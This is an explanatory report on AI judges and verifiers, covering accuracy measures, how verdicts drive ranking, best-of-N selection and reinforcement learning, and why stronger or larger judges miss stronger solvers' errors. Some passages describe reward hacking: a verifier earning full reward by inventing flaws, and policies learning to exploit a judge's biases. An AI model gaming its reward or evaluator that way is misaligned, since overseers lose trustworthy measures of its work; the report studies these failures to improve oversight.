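# Why better or larger AI judges do not automatically supervise better across models, domains and tasks

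## Judges, their accuracy and the jobs they are given

An AI judge is an AI model, nearly always a large language model, that evaluates what another AI model has written. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because chatbots' advice, essays and proofs can't be marked against a simple answer key. Judges' verdicts now help determine which models look best, which answers users see and what new models learn. Larger or more capable judges are often better at this work, but studies, most of them from 2025 and 2026, have found cases where a judge that did well in one setting did badly in another, and where using a larger judge did not fix the problem.

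### Forms of judging

Suppose a traveller asks a phone assistant when they will arrive if their train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. One answer correctly gives 16:25. Another gives 16:45, in a warmer tone and with a tip about the station café.

A judge that labels a single answer correct or incorrect is called a verifier. A judge can also score the answer, say from 0 to 9, which allows partial credit for a right time with a muddled explanation. Or it can read both answers and choose the better one, perhaps with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes a drawback of each of the last two methods. Choosing becomes impractical with many models because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while scores probably shift more than choices do when someone replaces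 the judge. In any of these roles, the judge may also see a reference answer, which is a known correct answer (here, 16:25) for comparison.

### Three jobs for the same verdicts

Judging answers to the train question can serve three purposes. In ranking, two companies' assistants answer the same few hundred travel questions, the judge marks the answers, and the assistant with more correct answers ranks first. In selection, one assistant writes eight answers to the traveller's question, and the phone shows only the one the judge scores highest. This is called best-of-N (here N is eight). In training, the judge's scores are used to change the assistant so that it earns higher ones. A judge whose scores are used for selection or training is called a reward model, and the model being trained is called the policy.

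Training on a judge's scores is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model shifts towards the attempts that score higher. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to the train question score 9, 7, 7 and 5, the average is 7 and the adjusted values are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the first answer more likely and the last less likely, then repeats the process with other prompts. Because only differences within the group matter, adding two points to every score has no effect, and giving every answer the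 same score provides no training signal. But a judge that gives an extra point for café tips will eventually train the model to fill its answers with them.

DeepSeek's later work on mathematical proofs uses AI judges for all three jobs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Those scores were the reward for a second model that wrote proofs and also learned to check them. On the hardest competition problems, this second model wrote many proofs, graded them itself, kept the 64 with the highest scores and refined those, for up to 16 rounds. To compare it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, the verifier judged each proof eight times and the majority verdict was used. That comparison is the weakest evidence of the results, because DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with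 that verifier and the other two had not. Human mathematicians graded the competition proofs, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

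Two judges each grade the same ten answers, five correct and five wrong. One judge is lenient and accepts all five correct answers and two of the wrong ones. The other is strict and rejects all five wrong answers and two of the correct ones.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on these ten answers | 80% | 80% |
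| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | 96% | 64% |
| Accuracy if 10% of answers are correct | 64% | 96% |

Both judges make two mistakes in ten, but they aren't interchangeable. The strict judge rejects two correct answers, but every answer it accepts is correct, so it suits a phone that will show only one answer. The lenient judge accepts seven answers, two of which are wrong.

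The hand-written programs that many laboratories use to compare a mathematical answer with the reference are strict judges of this sort. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested them in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they also rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, often because the policy had written the right quantity in an unexpected format. Language models in the same role accepted many of the correct answers that the programs had rejected, though some began to accept wrong ones once a policy trained against them.

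The last two rows of the table show why balanced accuracy is preferable. Only the judged model changes between them, from one that is nearly always right to one that is nearly always wrong, yet plain accuracy shifts by 32 points while balanced accuracy stays at 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case from practice with 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common, but the first finds more violations and has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

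Collot and colleagues also work out what a judge's errors do to a ranking. If a model's true share of correct answers is *p*, the judge will report

reported share = TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Subtract one model's reported share from another's and the gap between them comes out as the true gap multiplied by (TPR + TNR − 1). For both judges in the table that factor is 0.6. Two assistants that are truly right 50% and 70% of the time get 70% and 82% from the lenient judge and 30% and 42% from the strict one. The levels are far apart, but in each case the gap is 12 points and the better assistant comes out ahead. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of automatically written checking programs, uses the same factor, in percent, as its main score; a checker that gives the same verdict every time gets zero.

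In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing research work, judges from DeepSeek and Qwen gave the same pass or fail verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, the Qwen judge passed the item and the DeepSeek judge failed it, so the Qwen judge was more lenient. The rankings hardly changed between judges. Across three judges, the average rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 means identical order, though on only 20 tasks. The benchmark has no human verdicts on those items yet, so we don't know which of the two judges was right.

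The gap shrinks evenly only if the judge has the same two rates for both assistants. If the judge catches one assistant's mistakes more often than the other's, the reported gap can grow, vanish or change sign.

The rates also don't show whether a judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could get full reward in training by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws. They trained another model to check the flaws it listed. The quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores did not change.

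### Pairs, and agreement with people

When a judge chooses between two answers, the order in which it reads them can sway the choice, so evaluators usually ask twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives the judge credit only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on a single order but only 25% under this rule, and a judge that always picks the first answer falls from about 50% to zero. *JudgeBench* (2024) is slightly less strict because it also gives credit for a correct choice in one order and a tie in the other.

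Newer models still sometimes change their verdict when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, kept the same verdict after the swap in 65% of pairs. In *mimeo* (2026), xAI's grok-4.6 did so in 60% to 93% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question it was given.

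Much of what chatbots write has no right answer, so judges are measured by how often they agree with human raters. That figure depends heavily on how one treats ties. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared two recent judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with people on 150 pairs of research ideas. The judges gave the same verdict as the humans 64% and 65% of the time, and chose the opposite idea in only 10% and 7% of cases. In the rest, one verdict was a tie and the other was not. The human raters gave the same verdict as one another only 44% of the time, and chose opposite ideas in 10% of cases.

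A judge can score consistently and still disagree with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers came from a tiny, dated model, so these figures may not generalize. Human ratings are also an unreliable standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, examined how researchers reuse SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had judges score summaries one at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none, and then reported the correlation with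 the original ratings.

### Why a better solver should be a better judge

The expectation under test is that larger judges make fewer errors. Larger models solve more problems, and a model that can solve a problem should be able to recognise whether someone else's work has the right answer. Fewer errors should then lead to better rankings, selections and training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Variation in Verification* that developers commonly rely on this assumption when they use the strongest available model as their verifier.

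There are good reasons to expect a capable model to judge well. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check, but it also gives examples of the reverse, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Models that solve more problems also tend to judge better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across three benchmarks.

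An older study by Zheng and colleagues did the most to make AI judges respectable. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice. In both cases, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

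In the same paper, agreement was nearly 100% when one chatbot was far better than the other and about 70% when the two were close, so easy comparisons account for part of the headline figure. GPT-4 also made errors when judging mathematics. On ten problems, each shown with the answers in both orders, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one such case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it.

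Present-day AI judges have a mixed record of agreeing with experts. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest judges available in mid-2026. The judges mostly picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the other systems differently. Average rank correlations with the physicians were 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. The exact values deserve little weight, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking moves the statistic by a third.

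### Three changes that can break the expectation

Each figure above comes from judging particular models' answers on particular subjects for a particular purpose. A judge's quality transfers if it persists when any of these changes.

Different models make different kinds of mistakes. Asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, a weak assistant might treat the times as decimals, add 0.95 to 14.50 and answer 15:45. A stronger one might add the times correctly but overlook that the train crosses into another time zone. A judge that catches nearly all the decimal errors may miss most of the time-zone errors, so its true negative rate would be lower on the stronger assistant even though the judge hasn't changed.

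A new domain changes what the judge has to know or look for. A judge needs arithmetic to mark arrival times, but it has to read the source closely to decide whether a summary of the railway's refund rules has dropped an important exception. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) summarises results from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets, in which agreement between judges and people varied widely with the model, the property being judged and the type of data.

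The harm a judge's errors do depends on the task and on how its judgments are used. A uniformly harsh judge can still rank answers well. When a judge selects the one answer a user sees, frequent false acceptances are a serious problem because that answer may be one of them. Training is harder still, because the model being trained moves towards whatever the judge overrates and can learn to produce a flaw that was too rare to matter in a test. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges' agreement scores on a fixed test set were a poor guide to how well those judges trained a model.

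Training also changes the model being judged. After a few hundred steps, the policy writes answers unlike any the judge was tested on. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek warned that an old reward model may no longer be enough for the current policy, and tried a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

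## Checking the answers of weaker and stronger solvers

An AI judge's error rate depends on which solver's answers it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured this by keeping the verifier fixed while changing the solver or the problem. Every model in the study both solved problems and verified answers, so the study also tests the assumption that models that solve more problems are better verifiers.

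### Fifteen models in both roles

The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The open models ranged in size from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The test set had 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks cover mathematics, from school word problems to olympiad questions. One covers college-level knowledge, and three cover reasoning in ordinary language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short passage. Every problem has a known answer, which the researchers used for scoring and kept from the verifiers.

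Each of the 15 models attempted each problem 64 times. A model's ability was measured as its share of correct attempts over a set of problems. A problem's difficulty was measured as the share of correct attempts at that problem, averaged over all the models, so it is relative to these models. A score of 0.1 means the models solved the problem one time in ten.

The verifiers then read eight of each solver's 64 attempts at a problem, four correct and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of each. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

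### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

As problems got harder, verifiers' true positive rate fell in all three domains and across model families, meaning they rejected more of the correct answers. Their true negative rate showed no steady trend.

The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the solver's, and on hard problems their answer is often wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up the same. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags match only if he returns one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, arrived at 1/5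 and marked it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for such mistakes. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause of these rejections, but it leaves more than half of them unexplained, and the count comes from an AI judge.

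Comparing answers in this way can make a verifier less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. A wrong answer has an even chance of matching, so the verifier rejects only half of those, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

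Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Let *c* be the chance that the judge solves the problem and *k* the number of possible answers. Assume that the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, and that its wrong answers fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong options, whatever the solver chose. Its true positive rate is then *c*, and it accepts a share (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) of wrong answers, which gives

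balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)).

With *c* = 0 and *k* = 3, the formula gives the 25% above. At *c* = 1/*k*, where the judge solves no better than chance, it gives exactly 50%. For free-text answers, it approaches (1 + *c*)/2 because two wrong answers rarely match. In practice the formula gives an upper limit, because a judge and a solver that tend to make the same mistake will agree on wrong answers more often than it assumes.

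Chen and colleagues tested this prediction with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge. They measured the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, which equals balanced accuracy when the verdict is yes or no. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 27%, barely above chance, and its judging score was 0.49, no better than guessing. On factual questions, it solved 57% and scored 0.74 as a judge, just under the predicted ceiling of 0.78. Four open models showed the same contrast between the two subjects. The samples were small, at 210 and 360 answers for Sonnet. On a third test, a smaller Claude model scored above its ceiling, perhaps because that test could not separate easy questions from good judging.

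### Stronger solvers and accepted wrong answers

Strong and weak solvers fail on different problems, so a fair comparison of their errors has to use the same problems for both. Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each solver.

Verifiers caught a far smaller share of the stronger solvers' errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, was 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three domains and for nearly every verifier. The true positive rate, the share of correct answers accepted, rose with solver strength, but by less. It was already mostly above 0.7 for weaker solvers and approached 1.0 for the best ones.

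One problem shows the difference. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one more), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then also counted the case it had just called odd and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o, as a solver, left out the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36, with every later step consistent with that slip. Although Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem, it repeated the slip when it checked GPT-4o's solution step by step, and accepted the answer.

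Zhou and colleagues think this is typical. Weak solvers contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or stop without an answer, and a reader can notice all of these without solving the problem. A strong solver more often makes one early mistake and reasons soundly from there. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong answers from all 15 solvers for the obvious kinds of error and found fewer as the solvers got better.

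That is a correlation, but other work has found a similar pattern. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and examined cases where exactly one was right. The best judge sometimes had nearly perfect accuracy when the right solution came from the much stronger model, but judges were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one. Simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions.

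Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed one model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. Preference optimisation, a stage that pushes a model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer, raised its accuracy on school word problems from 66% to 82%. The researchers also showed AI raters the model's reasoning for wrong answers they had accepted after seeing only the final result. The raters then caught 72% of these errors before this stage of training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad reasoning read more smoothly.

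Misconceptions shared by a strong solver and a strong verifier could also explain part of the drop, as could errors in the answer keys. If a listed answer is wrong, a strong solver's right answer counts as a mistake, and so does the verifier's decision to accept it. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong solver's supposed errors than of a weak solver's. Zhou and colleagues checked the solvers' answers with several programs and two language models, which helps with odd formatting but can't reveal errors in the answer key.

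### What filtering gains

One use of a verifier is to discard the answers it rejects and keep the rest. If a share *p* of the solver's answers is correct, the verifier keeps *p* × TPR correct ones and (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR) wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those it keeps is therefore

accuracy after filtering = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR)).

If a solver gets 50 out of 100 answers right, a verifier with an assumed true positive rate of 0.9 keeps 45 of the correct ones on average. With a true negative rate of 0.68, it also keeps 16 wrong answers, so 74% of the answers it keeps are correct. With a true negative rate of 0.17, it keeps 41.5 wrong answers, and the share that is correct falls to 52%, barely above the 50% the solver achieves without a verifier.

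The benefit also depends on how good the solver was to start with. The table keeps the true positive rate at 0.9.

| Correct before filtering | Correct after, at TNR 0.68 | Correct after, at TNR 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

Strong solvers gain less from having a verifier filter their answers, because they produce few wrong answers and the verifier misses most of them. In the experiments, gains were largest for solvers of weak to middling ability. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole domains, it closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of solvers.

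Zhou and colleagues calculate filtered accuracy for each problem and then average it, using the unfiltered figure when a verifier rejects everything, so their results won't match the formula exactly. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the pooled version directly. They paired 12 solvers with 12 verifiers and gave each solver up to ten attempts to produce an answer the verifier accepted. The improvement predicted by the formula tracked the actual improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

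Zhou and colleagues also asked what a developer gains by replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o. They found very little gain in three cases. On very easy problems, both verifiers accepted nearly all the correct answers. On the hardest problems, neither judged well, and on answers from strong solvers, both missed most errors. In language reasoning, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest solver's wrong answers, and the small model rejected slightly more than GPT-4o did.

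In these cases, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by about 10 points at most, and often by less, so neither was worth much, including the cheaper one. On problems that were hard but not the hardest, GPT-4o improved the filtered answers substantially more than Qwen2.5-7B did, enough to justify its cost.

A strong model can also need fewer tokens (word fragments) as a verifier than as a solver. On the same 181 problems, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 95.4% when GPT-4o filtered its answers, about the same as the 95.2% GPT-4o scored by solving the problems itself. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer as a verifier and 482 as a solver. But Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% unaided, so the verifier added only 1.6 points.

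### Whether solving ability predicts judging ability

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were clearly better verifiers. The relation was nearly linear in mathematics and knowledge, and somewhat less so in language reasoning. This agrees with earlier studies and is the best evidence in Zhou and colleagues' work for using a stronger judge.

The relation between a verifier's ability to solve problems and its balanced accuracy depends on how hard the problems are. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the two correlated at above 0.9, but the gain was modest. In mathematics, a verifier that solved about 80% of these problems had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with about 0.70 for one that solved 50%. On hard problems, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 in mathematics and stayed flat in the other domains. In one band of hard mathematics problems,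 Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged equally well.

When problems are so easy that two models solve them all, their solving scores can't show which is better at finding other models' mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

Other studies also find that stronger models judge better on average, but that results vary widely. Lu and colleagues found that, across 21 models, better solvers were more accurate verifiers. How much a verifier improved a solver's answers depended more on which models were paired, and the gains were smallest when a model checked its own work. In Stephan and colleagues' experiments, larger judges generally did better, but Qwen2.5-14B beat Qwen2.5-72B by 3 to 4 points on all three mathematics benchmarks.

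Stephan and colleagues also report that solving scores explain 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. This supports the assumption less than it sounds, because they fitted a separate statistical model for each judge and included the solvers' scores, so much of the explained variation comes from the solvers and the benchmark. Judges are more accurate on good solvers' work, partly because they very reliably recognise when two answers are both correct.

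A sharper test is whether a judge does better on the particular questions it can answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. The judges did much better on questions they had answered correctly, at least partly because those were often easy questions that the other models had also answered correctly, and the judges tended to accept answers anyway. The share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, depending on the judge.

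Lin and colleagues therefore computed the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, after removing the linear effect of whether the judged answer was right. Across 11 judges and three benchmarks, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On college-level knowledge questions that the judges had answered correctly, they scored 0.90 to 0.97 on other models' right answers but only 0.46 to 0.75 on wrong ones. Knowing the answer helped less than one would expect, as with Qwen2.5-72B and the primes.

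When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average. This ties judging more closely to solving, which can help or hurt the verdicts. On the knowledge questions, it improved the verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half of them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, prompting the verifier to solve the problem first didn't remove the effects of difficulty or solver strength.

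The results at the two levels are compatible. Across many questions, a model with more knowledge and skill makes fewer mistakes in both answering and judging. On a single question, the judge must also apply that skill to the solver's reasoning, and a persuasive wrong answer can prevent this.

### Newer models

All 15 models in the main study are old by late 2026; GPT-4o, for example, dates from May 2024. Most of them also wrote only a short explanation before a verdict, whereas many current judges reason at length. In one of their checks on whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times the size of their largest open model. They again found more rejected correct answers on hard problems and more accepted errors from strong solvers.

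Versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length still missed more errors from stronger solvers. The longer reasoning did help on easier problems, where these verifiers caught more mistakes, an improvement the ordinary models had not shown.

The study closest to a 2026 replication is by Zhu and colleagues, who had small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge answers by seven solvers. On school word problems, the judges caught 47% to 77% of wrong answers from three small solvers, depending on the solver and on whether the judges could also judge the bare answer correctly. For the other four solvers, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4, they caught 7% to 50%. Results were less uniform on competition mathematics, where the judges caught at most 18% of Qwen3's errors but about 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's, as high a share as for the small solvers.

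These numbers are less reliable than the earlier ones. The strong solvers got 93% to 98% of the 200 sampled word problems right, so there were few errors to judge. The solvers' errors also came from different problems, and the raters had to give a verdict without reasoning first. The direction of the effect agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but its size in a current reasoning judge remains uncertain.

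Newer verifiers can handle difficult work. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger commercial models did better almost entirely because they caught more errors. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Stronger judges therefore helped catch flawed proofs, whose errors are harder to see when a strong solver wrote them.

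Much of that advantage didn't require a larger model. Naik and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty step and approved it, or filled a gap and gave the proof credit for the repair. They wrote prompts to counter these errors, ran 12 checks per proof and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the large models or slightly better. The study didn't sort the proofs by the strength of the model that wrote them, so it can't show whether the method works on the best solvers' errors.

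Not all verifiers accept too many answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, concludes that language-model verifiers lean towards accepting, and cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But it also describes a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid work and rejected 79% to 96% of bad work. Writing a checking program is a different task from reading an answer, and a program that accepts only one way of doing the job will reject other valid ways.

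When a verifier accepts too many wrong answers, asking it again may not help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that release an answer only if it passes several checks. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers. If each wrong answer has a 50% chance of passing each check, three checks let through one in eight. If half of the wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, three checks still let through half. An average error rate can't distinguish the two cases. The paper therefore recommends testing a verifier on errors made by the solver it will check, because a verifier that catches artificial mistakes or another model's mistakes may still miss that solver's.

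## Trained judges and the answers of newer models

If a judge misses a particular solver's errors, a developer can train it on examples of those errors. Fine-tuning is popular because a small fine-tuned judge can match a much larger model that is only prompted. But the examples come from the solvers available at the time, and new solvers appear every few months. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* measures how much a fine-tuned judge's performance drops when the solvers improve, and how much of that drop retraining reverses.

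### Two generations of solvers

The researchers collected answers from nine open models released between June 2024 and March 2025. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Each model answered each question 20 times. In mathematics, four models got 17% to 26% of their answers right, and the other five got 42% to 50%. The weaker group represents today's models, and the stronger group represents the models that will replace them.

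Judges compare two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, both from the same solver. If the answers came from different solvers, a judge could learn to prefer one solver's style. Random guessing scores 25%, because a judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the correct answer both times. The older and newer test sets use the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from harder questions.

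Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B served as judges. None of them trained on its own answers. Their teacher, GPT-4o, judged each training pair several times and explained its verdicts, which were then checked against the known answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the explanations that led to right verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses one explanation that led to the right verdict and one that led to the wrong verdict, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. A third recipe combines SFT and DPO at once.

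The study's measures are differences between accuracies. A(older, newer) is the accuracy of a judge trained on older answers and tested on newer ones. The training data is always named first.

- Change on newer answers: A(older, newer) − A(older, older)
- Gain from retraining: A(newer, newer) − A(older, newer)
- Change on older answers after retraining: A(newer, older) − A(older, older)
- Change on unseen questions: accuracy on questions absent from training, minus accuracy on training questions with fresh answers

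Retraining starts again from the original model and uses only newer answers. Mistral-24B, trained on older answers with both methods, scored 71.4% on older answers and 65.2% on newer ones, a drop of 6.2 points. The retrained version scored 71.1% on newer answers, 5.9 points higher than the first version, and 68.5% on older ones, 2.9 points lower.

The table gives the results in mathematics, in percentage points. The last two columns are for judges trained on older and on newer answers.

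| Judge | Recipe | Newer answers | Gain from retraining | Older answers after retraining | Unseen questions (older) | Unseen questions (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
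| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

With 2,500 pairs in each test set, every accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the smallest differences could be chance.

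### Harder answers or outdated training

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Without any fine-tuning, the three models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the same tests, an average loss of 3.5 points against 3.6 for the trained judges. So the newer answers were harder to judge whether or not a judge had been trained on older ones, as Zhou and colleagues found when untrained verifiers faced stronger solvers. The true effect on untrained judges may be even larger, because the two 8B models scored only 28% and 29% on newer answers and couldn't fall much further before they were guessing.

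Retraining gives better evidence that judges go out of date, because the test answers stay the same and only the training data changes. After retraining on stronger solvers' answers, all nine judges improved on newer answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. They did 1.1 points worse on average on older answers, where they should also have improved if stronger solvers' answers were simply better training material. Eight of the nine retrained judges scored higher on newer answers than on older ones, whereas the untrained models scored higher on older answers. Some of what a fine-tuned judge learns therefore applies mainly to the kind of solver it trained on.

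A developer can replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little accuracy on older answers, since the losses were at most 3.3 points. An outdated judge is much better than an untrained one. With both methods combined, training on older answers raised accuracy on newer answers by 24 to 28 points, and switching to newer training answers added another 4 to 8.

### The larger judge

Mistral-24B was the most accurate judge in mathematics under every recipe. Even its outdated versions beat the retrained 8B judges trained with the same recipe. With both methods, the outdated 24B judge scored 65.2% on newer answers, while the retrained 8B judges scored 59.3% and 60.9%. These results favour a larger judge with old training data over a smaller one with new data.

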